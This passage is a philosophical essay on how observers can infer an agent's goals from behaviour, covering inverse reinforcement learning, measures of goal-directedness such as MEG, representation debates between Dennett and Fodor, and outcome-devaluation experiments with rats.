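A hundred more left turns would practically rule out the gate as the goal but leave food and smell with a probability of one half each. For the last row, somebody covers the bowl with an airtight glass lid, which the dog knows how to push off, and hangs a cloth that smells of the food on the gate. A right turn now leaves three steps to the smell and five to the food. One turn in this setup distinguishes the two goals, which no number of turns in the original setup could do.

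Even this inference assumes that the dog knows where the food is. Baker and colleagues make the same assumption in their models, in which the agent knows the whole layout of the maze. A dog that trusts its nose more than its eyes might go to the cloth because it expects to find food there. If it keeps visiting the cloth after repeatedly finding no food, that explanation becomes less plausible.

Researchers in artificial intelligence know the problem from inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and a system learns to collect as much reward as it can. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the inverse method, gives the example of a self-driving car, for which a programmer would have to list everything that good driving involves, such as stopping at red lights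 and avoiding pedestrians, and decide how much each item matters. It would be easier to infer the reward function by watching a good driver.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that a large set of reward functions usually fits the observed behaviour. The extreme case is a reward of zero for everything, which makes any behaviour optimal because no behaviour earns more than another. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the reward of zero, but it doesn't help with the dog, because going left beats the alternatives by just as much if the dog wants the smell as if it wants the food.

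Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same amount to every reward, or doubling every reward, leaves the agent's preferences in the same order. But in the noisy-choice rule, doubling every reward has exactly the same effect as doubling β, so an observer who sees only the dog's turns can't tell a keen but careless dog from a lukewarm but careful one.

### Strange preferences or bad planning?

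The observer set β to 1 because she assumed that the dog usually takes the turn that serves its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what she could infer without any such assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner. The planner, which includes all the agent's biases and mistakes, turns the reward function into behaviour, and the observer sees only that behaviour.

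Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. One can always define a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any goal. More observation would not help, because they already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state of its environment.

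A dog that always goes to the food by the shortest route may want the food and plan well. It may instead want to avoid the food but always choose the action that serves this goal worst. It may want nothing and follow a fixed rule about where to turn. Or it may want only to make the turn it makes at each fork. These four descriptions predict exactly the same steps.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't favour the sensible description, although most people would call the last three absurd and choose the simplest. They measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would print it. Any reward function and planner that yield the dog's behaviour contain enough information to reproduce it, so they can't be much simpler than the behaviour. "It wants nothing and follows this rule" adds almost no information to the behaviour, so it is one of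 the simplest descriptions available. Saying that the dog wants to avoid the food and plans perversely is only slightly more complex than the sensible description, because the program needs just two extra minus signs.

The argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the proof that any reward function fits. A program's length depends on the computer language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the sensible description could be the shortest in a contrived language. They rely on the claim that this wouldn't happen in any reasonable language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Still, the argument is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify goals just by choosing the shortest description. For example, a dog that follows a fixed rule passes Dennett's test for a real pattern as easily as a dog that wants its dinner.

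People make systematic mistakes. A woman wants to send in her tax return on time, yet every January she puts it off until she has to pay a fine. The noisy-choice rule treats mistakes as random, so an observer using it could explain one late return as a mistake, but after ten would conclude that she prefers paying the fine. Armstrong and Mindermann report that some researchers avoid this by building in particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the present, and inferring the person's biases and preferences together. This works only if the researchers know which biases to look for.

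Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the agent's rewards or planner that she can't get from observation. They think people must already share some, since people often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Lewis's requirement that an agent's desires should give it good reasons for what it does is one such assumption. It excludes the perverse dog, because wanting to avoid the food is no reason to walk up to it.

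### Predicting an agent somewhere new

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments and tries to produce as many good outcomes as possible. So far, the first treatment has worked for 40% of patients and the second for 60%, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. The observer may still be unable to tell which treatment the system will choose for patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level.

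Two different accounts of cause and effect fit everything the observer has seen. Under one, the first treatment would work for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the first would work for 80% and the second for 40%. The observer knows the system's goal, but the situation is new to both of them, and the system might be relying on either account. She therefore can't tell which treatment it will choose.

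Bellot and colleagues assume that the system always chooses what it believes to be best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it. Even under these generous assumptions, they find that behaviour there only partly determines behaviour elsewhere. They call a system weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one of its options, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. They also give an exact test of whether she can rule out an option. Roughly, this is easier if the new conditions were already common among the cases she has observed. In the medical example, she can't rule out either treatment.

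Dennett requires that a goal predict more than the behaviour that suggested it, but a failed prediction does not necessarily count against the goal, since it may be evidence about the agent's beliefs instead. If someone moves a dog's bowl during the night and the dog goes to the old place in the morning, the observer should not immediately give up the idea that it wants food.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts

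Bayes' rule compares goals with one another, so the probabilities add up to one even if the agent has no goal. If the wind blew a leaf to the left at the fork twice, the calculation would give a probability of 0.98 that the leaf wanted the food. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, try to measure how far a system is directed at a goal at all. They take up Dennett's idea that an observer may attribute a goal if doing so helps her to predict behaviour, and they measure how much it helps. For a choice among n actions, their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, comes to:

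MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [log P(action | goal, β) − log(1/n)]

The first term is the logarithm of the probability of the system's action under the noisy-choice rule, and the second is the logarithm of its probability under a blind guess. The difference is the improvement over guessing, which the observer averages over the system's behaviour. She uses whichever β makes the average highest, so that a clumsy system can still count as directed at something. If there are several decisions, she adds up the improvements. "Maximum entropy" means that the noisy-choice rule is the most random way of behaving that achieves a given level of success, so an observer who uses it assumes as little as possible about the agent apart from its goal and how good it is at reaching it.

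In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid with cheese on its left or right with equal probability. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. With the best β, the rule gives a probability of 0.8 to going towards the cheese and 0.2 to going away. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50, compared with log 0.5, or −0.69, for a blind guess. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A dog that turned towards its food 88% of the time would score 0.33 at each fork. Over many visits, a leaf that blew left and right equally often would score zero.

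The score has some desirable properties. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change it, and a system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect. But a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69 for getting it, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. A thermostat that never switched the heating the wrong way would get the maximum score for keeping the room at its set temperature, so people who think thermostats have no goals won't find the measure persuasive.

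It also doesn't reliably separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect an outcome only through some earlier step, the system scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome. For example, if the dog's turns affect whether it eats only through whether it reaches the bowl, it will score at least as high for reaching the bowl as for eating, so the score can't show that it goes to the bowl in order to eat.

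In one experiment, researchers scored simulated agents that had to cross a windy grid beside a cliff. The more random they made an agent's choices, the closer its score fell to zero. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, optimal agents scored lower for reaching it, since more ways of behaving now succeeded. But the score stayed high when the researchers searched for the goal that best fitted the agents' choices. The agents went to the nearest target squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted their choices better than the goal they had been given.

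An observer also has to decide which outcomes to consider. If these include the agent's own actions, any agent with completely fixed habits gets the maximum score for doing exactly what it does, like the dog that wants only to make the turns it makes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the agent's own actions out of the outcomes. If the observer also leaves out the outcome the agent is pursuing, the agent's score may be misleadingly low.

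### How finely to state a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. They imagine the mouse in a maze without cheese. Every route is equally good, so nothing distinguishes a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering about, and MEG is zero for both. They point out that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this maze, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. People also search for things that aren't there, as when a man goes through every drawer in the house for keys he left at work.

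This shows that the score can miss a goal, which MacDermott and colleagues accept. They say that MEG measures the evidence that certain outcomes provide, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. The observer may find evidence elsewhere. If she puts cheese in the maze on some days and the mouse always goes to it, she has some reason to think it is looking for cheese on the other days too.

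Their question about how finely to state a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat the cheese now or be content to claim it and eat it later. An observer can always add a condition to a goal, and the longer description may fit everything the mouse has done as well as the shorter one. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is a general way to choose between the two. The agents on the windy grid raised a similar problem in reverse, since the narrower goal fitted them better even though the researchers had given them the wider one.

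An observer could answer some of these questions. She can replace the cheese with cream cheese, or offer a different food, and see whether the mouse still comes. But she can't test every condition, and some may make no difference to anything a mouse could do. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the legal right to cheese would satisfy the goal of obtaining it. That might be a sensible question about a shopper, but nothing a mouse does could be evidence either way.

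They also imagine two mice, each of which can see what the other decides. When one turns away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or it may be bluffing. To interpret either mouse, the observer has to consider what that mouse expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it. The calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. This seems to be a practical difficulty, and it doesn't show that a mouse's goal depends on who is watching.

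Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. That is true of MEG, but the observer has less freedom than their title suggests. She chooses which outcomes and actions to include, and the mouse's behaviour then fixes the score. If the mouse always ignores the cheese, no choice of β will give it a high score for getting cheese.

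### Changing the situation or assuming more

Moving the smell is an example of a general remedy, which is to watch the agent in different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Amin and Singh that an observer who sees an always-optimal agent in a wide enough range of environments can work out its rewards, except for their scale, which is a harmless ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that for agents that follow a noisy-choice rule, two sufficiently different environments can be enough to recover the reward function up to a constant. The observer can also recover it by watching the agent in one environment with two different discount factors, which set how much less the agent values a reward for each step of delay.

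These results hold only if the agent's reward function stays the same throughout. A dog that goes to the food on Monday and to the gate on Tuesday may have one goal that fits both days, such as finding company, or it may want different things on each day. If the observer is always ready to say that the goal has changed, she learns nothing by comparing the two days. In the third experiment by Baker and colleagues, versions of the calculation that let goals change freely predicted people's judgements poorly (a correlation of 0.54), for much the same reason. The observer therefore has to assume that goals last for a while, which is usually reasonable for a hungry dog but less so for one that is often distracted by squirrels.

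Changing the situation doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A dog that wants to avoid food but always picks the worst way to do so will follow the bowl wherever anyone moves it, just as a dog that wants food and plans well would. The observer has to assume more about the agent. For example, she could keep the dog from eating for half a day, assume that it now wants food, and see how reliably it takes the shortest path to the bowl. This would give her a value of β to use when she doesn't know what the dog wants. The inference rests on the assumption that hungry dogs want food. A determined sceptic could reject this assumption, but it is far more plausible than the alternatives, and the observer can state it exactly.

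Assumptions about how an agent plans are safest when the agent is familiar. People know a lot about what dogs need and which mistakes other people make. They know much less about an unfamiliar animal or a new kind of machine, so a wrong assumption about its planning could lead an observer to attribute the wrong goal with confidence. In such cases, she should check whether the same goal best explains the agent's behavior under several plausible assumptions about how it plans. If it does, she has good reason to accept that goal. If one assumption suggests that the agent wants food and another that it wants to reach a gate, watching it has not settled what it wants.

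Sometimes two goals would lead to the same behaviour in every situation the agent could meet, under any reasonable assumptions about how it plans. Interpretationists will look no further, but anyone who thinks a goal is a state inside the agent will want to look for the difference there.

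## Must a goal be represented inside the agent?

In "A Cure for the Common Code?", his review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Dennett reports that the designer of a chess program complained about a rival program, "it thinks it should get its queen out early". Dennett considers the complaint accurate and useful, since anyone who played the rival program could count on chasing its queen around the board. Yet nothing stored in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Fodor holds that to want or believe something is to have an inner representation with that meaning, which plays the right part in one's thinking. If Dennett is right, an observer could correctly say what a system is trying to do even when nothing inside it represents that outcome.

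### Storing a rule and following one

Fodor's answer, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), is the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains, this covers only the beliefs and desires that play a causal role in a person's thinking. On this view, if Nora's desire for tea sends her to the kitchen, something in her must stand for having tea. Most people also believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but few have ever thought about it, so that belief doesn't need its own representation.

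Fodor also distinguishes representations from the rules for handling them. A woman who knows that the bakery shuts on Sundays, and that today is Sunday, concludes that it is shut. She thinks about the bakery and the day, and follows a rule of logic without consulting it. Fodor would treat the chess program in the same way, since it represents where the pieces are but never consults a rule about bringing out its queen. His theory therefore doesn't require the program to contain such a rule.

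Whether this disposes of the example depends on how the program works, which Dennett doesn't tell us. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, imagines several ways to build it. In one, a rule makes the program adopt, in certain circumstances, the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise early in the game, the running program will construct the goal of deploying its queen, though nobody wrote that goal into the code. Cummins finds this version uninteresting because the goal is explicitly represented. But it shows that an engineer could read all the code and miss a goal that appears only when the program runs.

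In another version, the program checks its least valuable pieces first and reaches the queen only if no other piece has a good enough move. Its programmer, thinking mainly of later stages of the game, made it score aggressive moves highly. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program soon rejects its pawn and knight moves and reaches the queen. It then behaves as if it had decided that it must move its queen, but nothing in it represents early queen moves as desirable.

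The program's opponents may even be part of the reason its queen comes out early. Suppose the program uses poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good players who want to draw the queen out respond by threatening the program's knights, which it can protect only with its queen. Cummins compares this to the directions "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon". They will get a driver to the right house if the station wagon is parked in its usual place, but nobody could work out the address from the directions alone.

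Finally, the program might contain the instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. Cummins denies that even this program believes it should deploy its queen, although it looks like the best case for Dennett. The programmer believed that the queen should come out early, but the program carries out the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. The program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it can use them as premises in its reasoning and revise them when the evidence changes, but it can't do either with the instruction.

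An observer could tell some of these programs apart without looking inside them, by playing against them and leaving their knights alone. The last program would still bring its queen out, while the one with poor tactics would keep its queen at home. Dennett expects a correct attribution to keep predicting behaviour in new situations, so he too has a reason to say that the program with poor tactics was never trying to get its queen out. His example is strongest when a program brings its queen out against every kind of opponent. There he does disagree with Fodor and Cummins, who would still say that the program has no such goal unless something in it represents the queen being out.

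Fodor's reply is less convincing for the goal of winning. A simple chess program may score each position and choose the move that leads to the highest score, without storing any statement that it should win. By Cummins's standard, it carries out that aim without representing it. Storing the words "I should win" would not help, because the program would then need an instruction to do what the words say. If it had to represent that instruction too, it would need another, and so on forever. At some point the system has to be built to bring about what it represents. Fodor can accept this, since he thinks a representation counts as a desire because of how it works in the system, but it means that storing a representation is never enough to give an agent a goal.

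Cummins's conditions for belief may also be too strict for goals. Sinigaglia and Butterfill describe evidence that when someone reaches for a box, her motor system represents the outcome, grasping the box, as well as the movements of her arm. This representation triggers processes that select movements likely to produce the outcome, but she can't use it as a premise in reasoning about what to do. If Sinigaglia and Butterfill are right, an agent can represent a goal in a form it can't think about or report.

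In his *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988), Dennett agrees that we can't do without talk of beliefs and desires, but he denies that this shows that each one is a separate state with a definite meaning. He compares Fodor's theory with early genetics, which treated each gene as a distinct unit. Biologists learned a great deal from this oversimplification, and they could discover where it failed only by using it. Dennett therefore thinks Fodor's theory is worth trying, though he expects researchers to find that the brain does not contain a separate item for every desire.

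### Block's machine

Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) argues that behaviour alone cannot settle what is going on in a mind. He imagines that programmers have listed every sensible typed conversation that could fit in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and types the fourth. For an hour, it would converse as well as a person. Block thinks it would have no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

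Such a machine could say that it was worried about its daughter's exams, and give sensible answers to any question about her, though nothing in it worried or hoped. It could never be built, because the list would need more entries than there are particles in the universe, but Block's argument requires only that it be possible in principle. If two systems could behave identically while only one was thinking, then thinking does not consist in behaviour.

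Programmers have worked out the best play in every chess ending with seven or fewer pieces, and a program that reaches such an ending can look up its move in a table. If the table lists only positions and moves, the program chooses its move just by matching the position. Its opponent would still naturally say that it was trying to checkmate her, and assuming this would be her best way to predict its moves. The goal of checkmate shaped the table when its makers worked backwards from positions in which one king had already lost.

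An interpretationist can accept that the machine wants to win and say that there is nothing more to wanting than this. Or she can say that her theory is about what a system would do in all sorts of circumstances, and that the machine would be helpless if the rules changed so that the player who gets checkmated wins. The second reply is more attractive, and it succeeds against the chess table, but not against Block's argument in general, because he could add the changed rules to the table, along with any other test she thought of. She would then have to say that a table of that size is so remote from anything possible that our judgements about it are worthless. That is reasonable for a list with more entries than there are particles, but in saying it she concedes that she relies on facts about how real systems manage to behave so flexibly.

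### Goals without representations

Block's machine is a reason to care about how a system produces its behaviour, but not necessarily a reason to require representations. Several accounts require a goal-directed system to work in a certain way but don't require it to represent its goal. Most people would hesitate to say that a thermostat has a goal. Almost nobody thinks that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is trying to get there, so an account that counts the ball as goal-directed is probably too broad.

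Rosenblueth, Wiener and Julian Bigelow used "feedback" to mean that a system's remaining distance from its goal controls what it does next. Their 1943 definition of goal-directed behaviour included the thermostat. A torpedo that homes in on the noise of a ship's engines, for example, steers right when the noise is to its right. They contrast this with a snake striking at a frog. Once the strike has begun, the snake gets no information from the frog and so can't correct its aim.

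The ball is hard to exclude. The further it is from the bottom of a round bowl, the harder gravity pulls it back, so in a sense the remaining distance controls its movement. Rosenblueth and his colleagues can say that the ball receives a push rather than a signal. They would then have to explain what a signal is, and it is hard to do that without saying that a signal carries information about the goal, which is close to saying that it represents the goal.

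They also define a goal partly by a relation to some other object, such as the torpedo's collision with the ship. The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that there may be no such object. A cat can wait for a mouse beside an empty mousehole, with no mouse there to send it signals. If goals are represented, this is easy to explain, because a cat can represent a mouse that isn't there.

A thermostat can work towards a temperature that the room never reaches, such as 20 degrees in a house with a broken boiler. The position of its dial affects when it switches on, and the room can fail to match that setting. On an undemanding view of representation, this is enough for the thermostat to represent its goal. People who find this absurd usually require more of a representation, for example that it can combine with others or guide several kinds of action.

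**Persistence and plasticity.** In *Teleology Revisited* (1977), the philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for marks of goal-directed behaviour that a biologist could observe. A system shows plasticity if it can reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence if it compensates for disturbances on the way. A dog shows both when it tries the latch, then the fence, and comes back after someone carries it indoors. But these criteria are too broad, because a ball in a bowl also meets them. It rolls to the bottom from wherever someone places it, and rolls back if nudged.

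Nagel therefore added that the disturbance and the response must be independent, meaning that the laws of nature would allow any combination of the two at a given moment. Physics allows the boiler in a cold room to be either on or off, and it takes a thermostat to link the boiler to the temperature. On this account, the thermostat has a goal but the ball doesn't, because the ball's distance from the bottom and the force pulling it back can't vary separately.

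This gives the answers most people want, but it depends on what the observer holds fixed. Given the thermostat's wiring, the temperature of the room determines whether the boiler comes on, so Nagel has to ignore the wiring to say that the two are independent. A critic could ask why he can't also ignore the shape of the bowl, since the force on the ball at a given height would be different on a different slope. Unlike the slope, the wiring seems to be a special arrangement for keeping the room warm, but saying so brings back the idea of purpose that Nagel wanted to explain.

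In "Upper-directed systems" (2012), the biologist Daniel McShea argues that persistence and plasticity are possible because a goal-directed thing moves within something larger that guides it. A bacterium swimming towards food is inside a cloud of chemicals that gets denser near the source. If it drifts off course, it is still in the cloud, which can direct it from its new position. On this account, the bacterium keeps heading for the food mainly because of the cloud, not because it contains a map.

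A thermostat seems to qualify, since the surrounding air directs its switching. A ball in a bowl seems to qualify too, because the bowl and the pull of gravity extend well beyond the ball and guide it from wherever it starts. McShea treats persistence and plasticity as matters of degree, so he could say the ball is only very slightly goal-directed. That reply is consistent, but it gives up the ordinary view that the ball isn't trying at all.

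What directs the cat at the empty mousehole is less clear. McShea has since suggested that wants are large-scale brain states, and that an animal's particular thoughts and movements take place within them, as the bacterium swims within its cloud. The direction then comes from outside the movement but inside the cat. This explains the cat's behavior, but it also makes his view more like the theories of inner states that it seemed to replace.

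Butterfill and Ian Apperly suggest that an outcome is the goal of some movements if their function is to bring it about. Michael and Christensen (2016), in *Flexible Goal Attribution in Early Mindreading*, quote Butterfill and Apperly's simplest version, which requires that actions of the same type have produced the outcome in the past and that the present action occurs partly because they did. If a child has often got milk by banging her cup and now bangs it partly because that worked, milk is her goal, whether or not she is thinking of it.

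This account easily excludes the ball in the bowl, because the ball's past rolls to the bottom don't explain why it rolls there today. A thermostat is a less clear case. Manufacturers keep making thermostats because their switching has kept rooms warm, so the switching appears to have a function. The account has more trouble with novelty. If a dog drags a chair to the fence for the first time and climbs over, no earlier chair-dragging explains what it does. We could say that the action belongs to a broader type, such as getting past obstacles, but almost any action belongs to some type that has worked before.

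Butterfill and Apperly were trying to explain how infants might think about goals before they understand minds, not to give a complete theory of what goals are. Michael and Christensen object that their account is incomplete even for that purpose, because it doesn't explain how an infant could pick out the right outcome. For example, someone who reaches for a tap probably wants to turn it on if no water is running and off if it is. But this objection is about how an observer identifies a goal, not about what makes an outcome a goal.

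### What an agent would do if its actions had different effects

In the accounts so far, a system can qualify by what it does or has done. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents by what they *would* do. An agent is a system that would adapt its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock may happen to be just the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't trying to stop the water.

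They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese either by going right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is there:

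P(cheese | chooses right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left gives it a probability of only 0.30. If someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, the probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese on the right should set off to the left. If someone instead moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse on the original ice should choose left. If the mouse switches its choice after learning of such changes, its behaviour depends on what its actions lead to.

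This also gives a way to separate means from ends, which MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness couldn't reliably do. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), Kenton and colleagues' summary of the paper, describes how. The mouse adapts both to changes in the ice and to changes in where the cheese is. Suppose the researchers make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, reaching a particular square was only a means. If it would adapt to changes in the cheese regardless of what else the cheese led to, the cheese is the end.

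By this definition, neither a ball nor a thermostat is an agent. The ball would roll to the bottom of the bowl whatever happened when it got there. If an engineer replaces the thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have wired it the other way round if they had known that the device would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This description fits Block's machine and the chess table well.

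Kenton and colleagues also object to definitions that use only what a system actually does. Laurent Orseau and colleagues propose one such definition, a version of the intentional stance on which a system is an agent if citing a goal makes the description of its behaviour much shorter. The mouse would not count as an agent if it made only a single choice between left and right, because that behaviour is already too short to compress. The rock might count as one, because the goal of stopping the water describes its behaviour perfectly. Kenton and colleagues avoid both results by asking what would happen under different conditions.

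Their definition doesn't mention representation, but it requires the agent to be aware of the change. They suggest that the mouse could become aware by learning over many trials. It seems the mouse could then qualify as an agent in two different ways. It might know that the cheese has moved and work out which way to go, or it might keep going right out of habit, find nothing there, and gradually stop. It adapts in both cases, but only in the first does it seem to act because of where it expects to find cheese.

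### Rats that no longer want the sugar

Psychologists distinguish these cases with an experiment called outcome devaluation. They train an animal to do something for a reward, make it dislike the reward, and then see whether it still does the thing. The best-known version is in Adams and Dickinson's 1981 paper, "Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation".

Researchers gave hungry rats two kinds of pellet, one of sugar and one of mixed food. Each rat could earn one kind by pressing a lever, while the other kind arrived regardless of what it did. The researchers then removed the lever, let each rat eat one kind of pellet, and injected it with lithium chloride to make it ill. Rats avoid foods that seem to have made them sick, so some now disliked the pellets they had worked for and others disliked the free ones. Finally, the researchers returned the lever, but pressing it no longer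 produced anything.

The rats that had learned to dislike the sugar pellets they used to earn pressed the lever less than the rats that had learned to dislike the free pellets. Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food, so sickness alone can't explain the difference. The rats got no pellets during the test, so they couldn't have learned by trial and error that pressing the lever now led to something nasty. They seem to have combined two things they learned separately, that the lever gives sugar and that sugar is disgusting.

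This should not happen under an older explanation of lever-pressing, in which a reward strengthens the connection between seeing the lever and pressing it. The rat need not retain any information about what the reward was. It would keep pressing when it saw the lever, because nothing that happened to the sugar afterwards could affect the connection.

Rats with more training behave much like that. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned a pellet for each of 100 presses pressed less after the devaluation, but those that had done so for 500 presses did not. The extra practice had apparently turned an action performed for sugar into a habit. In later experiments, rats with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a brain region, remained sensitive to devaluation even after long training. This suggests that the brain has separate mechanisms for the two kinds of behaviour, rather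 than a single mechanism that becomes less sensitive to the outcome.

Extensive practice doesn't always remove the effect. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods can remain sensitive to changes in the foods' value. Studies of people have had mixed results, and Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits by extra training. But people do seem to have habits of this kind. In an experiment by David Neal and colleagues, people who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much when it was a week old as when it was fresh, though they said they disliked the stale popcorn. People without the habit ate less when it was stale.

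Before the experimenter devalues the sugar, the two sorts of rat behave alike, pressing the same lever and eating what comes out. An observer would say that both press the lever to get sugar, and by several of the accounts above she would be right. On Butterfill and Apperly's simplest definition, the habitual rat's pressing has the function of producing sugar, since it occurs because earlier presses produced sugar. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, the habitual rat might well count as adapting, since it would eventually stop pressing if the pellets kept coming after it had learned to dislike them. But during the test, when there is no sugar to learn from, it keeps pressing the lever even though it would refuse to eat the sugar.

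### Belief, desire and a retreating food bowl

Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson turned this into a general standard in "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990). They require evidence of both desire and belief before saying that an animal acts because it wants something and believes its action will get it. The desire criterion is that the action must depend on how much the animal currently values the outcome, which can be tested by devaluing the outcome. The belief criterion is that the action must depend on the animal's knowledge that the action causes the outcome. A man who flicks a light switch knowing that the power is out fails the belief criterion, even if he wants light.

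One of their examples, similar to the mouse on the slippery ice, is Wayne Hershberger's experiment with chicks. He put them in a runway with a food bowl that moved away twice as fast as they approached it. To reach the food, a chick had to walk away from it, and the bowl would then catch up. The chicks kept running towards the bowl and failed to learn to walk away. This suggests that a chick would run towards food whether or not running helped, although anybody watching a hungry chick run to its food in a farmyard would say that it runs because it thinks this will get it there.

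Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff think Heyes and Dickinson expect too much. Food in the real world doesn't behave like the bowl, so a chick might have beliefs about how to reach food and still be unable to revise them in such a strange setting. People who try to draw while looking only at a mirror also keep moving the pencil the wrong way, but nobody concludes that they aren't trying to draw. This objection seems right as a warning against reading too much into one failure, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from successes, such as those of the rats with little training.

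Some state in the animals must have distinguished the food they earned from the food they didn't. Otherwise, their lever pressing could not have depended on which food was made disgusting. This state must also have linked the lever to the earned food, not just to the act of pressing. Many people would call a state with this role a representation of a goal. It need not be a sentence, and it could be much cruder than a person's thought of sugar.

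How much a rat values the food also appears to depend on what it has tasted. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found that after a single bout of sickness, rats went on pressing for sugar water unless they were allowed to taste it again before the test. Apparently the illness had changed how they would react to the taste, but they had to experience that reaction before it affected what they worked for. An observer who knew only that the sugar water now disgusted them would have wrongly expected the rats that had not retasted it to stop pressing.

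Interpretationists can accept all of this, because the experiment compares behaviour in different circumstances, and the best interpretation of a habitual rat is not that it presses because it wants sugar. They might add that a system that passed every such test would have the goal, whatever was inside it. The results can't refute them, but they make a purely behavioural attribution harder to defend in practice, since the simplest explanation for why one rat stops and another continues is that the expectation of sugar helps cause the first rat's behaviour but not the second's.

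### Behaving as if to maximise fitness

Biologists often attribute to organisms the goal of leaving as many descendants as possible, though hardly any organism could represent that goal. They predict, for example, that a bird will lay about as many eggs as the number of chicks it can feed, because fewer chicks would survive if it laid more. The bird behaves as if it had the goal, but it has no idea of descendants in general or of reproductive fitness, the biologist's measure of success in leaving them. Even people, who can learn what fitness is, seldom try to maximise it.

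In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha asks when this way of talking is legitimate. He distinguishes it from treating natural selection itself as an agent, as when someone says that nature "chose" the shape of a wing. He argues that treating the organism as an agent makes sense only if it has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved to serve one overall end. A bird's nest-building, egg-laying and feeding, for example, all contribute to raising young. An organism whose parts worked against each other would not be well described as trying to do anything.

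Real organisms don't always have this unity. Some male mice carry a stretch of DNA that disables sperm without it, so far more than half of their offspring inherit it, though the mice may be less fertile as a result. It is misleading to say that everything in such a mouse's body works towards the mouse's reproduction. Okasha's condition gives biologists a reason to attribute this goal in some cases and not in others, even though no one thinks the organism ever represents it.

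The attribution also fails when the surroundings change too quickly. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually the sea. On a beach with street lamps, many crawl inland and die. If a turtle were trying to survive and reproduce in the way that a lightly trained rat is trying to get sugar, it should change course once it has a chance to notice where the lamps lead, but it keeps crawling towards them. Over many generations, turtles that turned away from lamps might leave more descendants, and the species might change. Natural selection, rather than anything a single turtle wants, would have produced that change, much as a thermostat's designers would alter it after learning that the heater had become a cooler.

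## Can an agent aim at something it has no concept of?

A bird that matches the number of eggs it lays to the number of chicks it can feed has no concept of fitness. A dog barking up a tree after a cat is harder to judge. It has surely noticed the tree and the cat, but it may not think of either as we do. Davidson concluded that such a dog has no beliefs or desires, and so isn't trying to catch anything. Most of the arguments for this are about belief, but they apply equally to goals, since a dog can hardly want a cat it has no way of thinking about.

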